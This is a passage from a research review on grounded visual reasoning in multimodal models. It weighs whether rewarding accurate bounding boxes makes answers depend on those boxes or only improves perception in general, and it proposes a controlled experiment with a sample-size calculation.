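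The 60.9 points are a correlation and don't estimate the gain from a reward. Easy images make both accurate descriptions and right answers more likely. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared several responses to the same question, the lift for citing visual evidence, a related behaviour, was only 11 to 15 points, compared with 34.9 in the full data. That comparison used two smaller models and one benchmark, and it did not include the accuracy of visual claims. GPT-4o also had the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a description as accurate if it led to that answer. The reported checks of its labels used text-only responses, so they don't show how well it labelled claims about images.

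### Grounding as a training aid

Someone who cares only about accuracy could argue that it doesn't matter whether a model's answer causally depends on the box it draws. Learning to draw good boxes may improve how the model processes images, and this may make its answers more accurate even if it never uses the boxes.

Several results fit this reply. ViGoRL scored about 4 points higher on SAT-2 than a version trained in the same way without coordinates, yet Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't need its reasoning. When they suppressed the reasoning, its lead over the original model on CV-Bench grew from 3.7 to 5.2 points. OP-HRG's self-checking likewise helped mainly during training. Sarch and colleagues instead proposed that ViGoRL's coordinates help during reasoning by directing the model to the relevant parts of the image. The existing results can't show which explanation is right, because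 the suppression test did not include the version trained without coordinates.

A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, require both to write a box before the answer, and reward the box's position in only one. It would then test both copies with their own boxes, with no written steps, and with a wrong box inserted before the answer. The two explanations predict different results for the copy trained with the box reward.

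| Explanation | Own boxes | No written steps | Wrong box inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer uses the written box | ahead | lead shrinks or disappears | accuracy falls |
| The reward improved perception in general | ahead | lead remains | accuracy hardly changes |

Both could be partly true, in which case the lead would shrink but not disappear. A third copy could be trained to draw boxes only on separate questions, so that a box never came before an answer. If it improved as much as the copy with the box reward, the benefit would not require a box in the response.

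The experiment would need several random seeds and a large test set. V* has only 191 questions, so if two models are each about 90% accurate on it and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points. That is as large as the gains TreeVGR and ViRL made on V* by rewarding accurate locations. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1 point.

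The result would matter most to people who use the box to check the answer. If the reward only improves perception in general, a safety inspector may get more accurate verdicts, but a correct box around the helmet would not show that the model based its verdict on that box.
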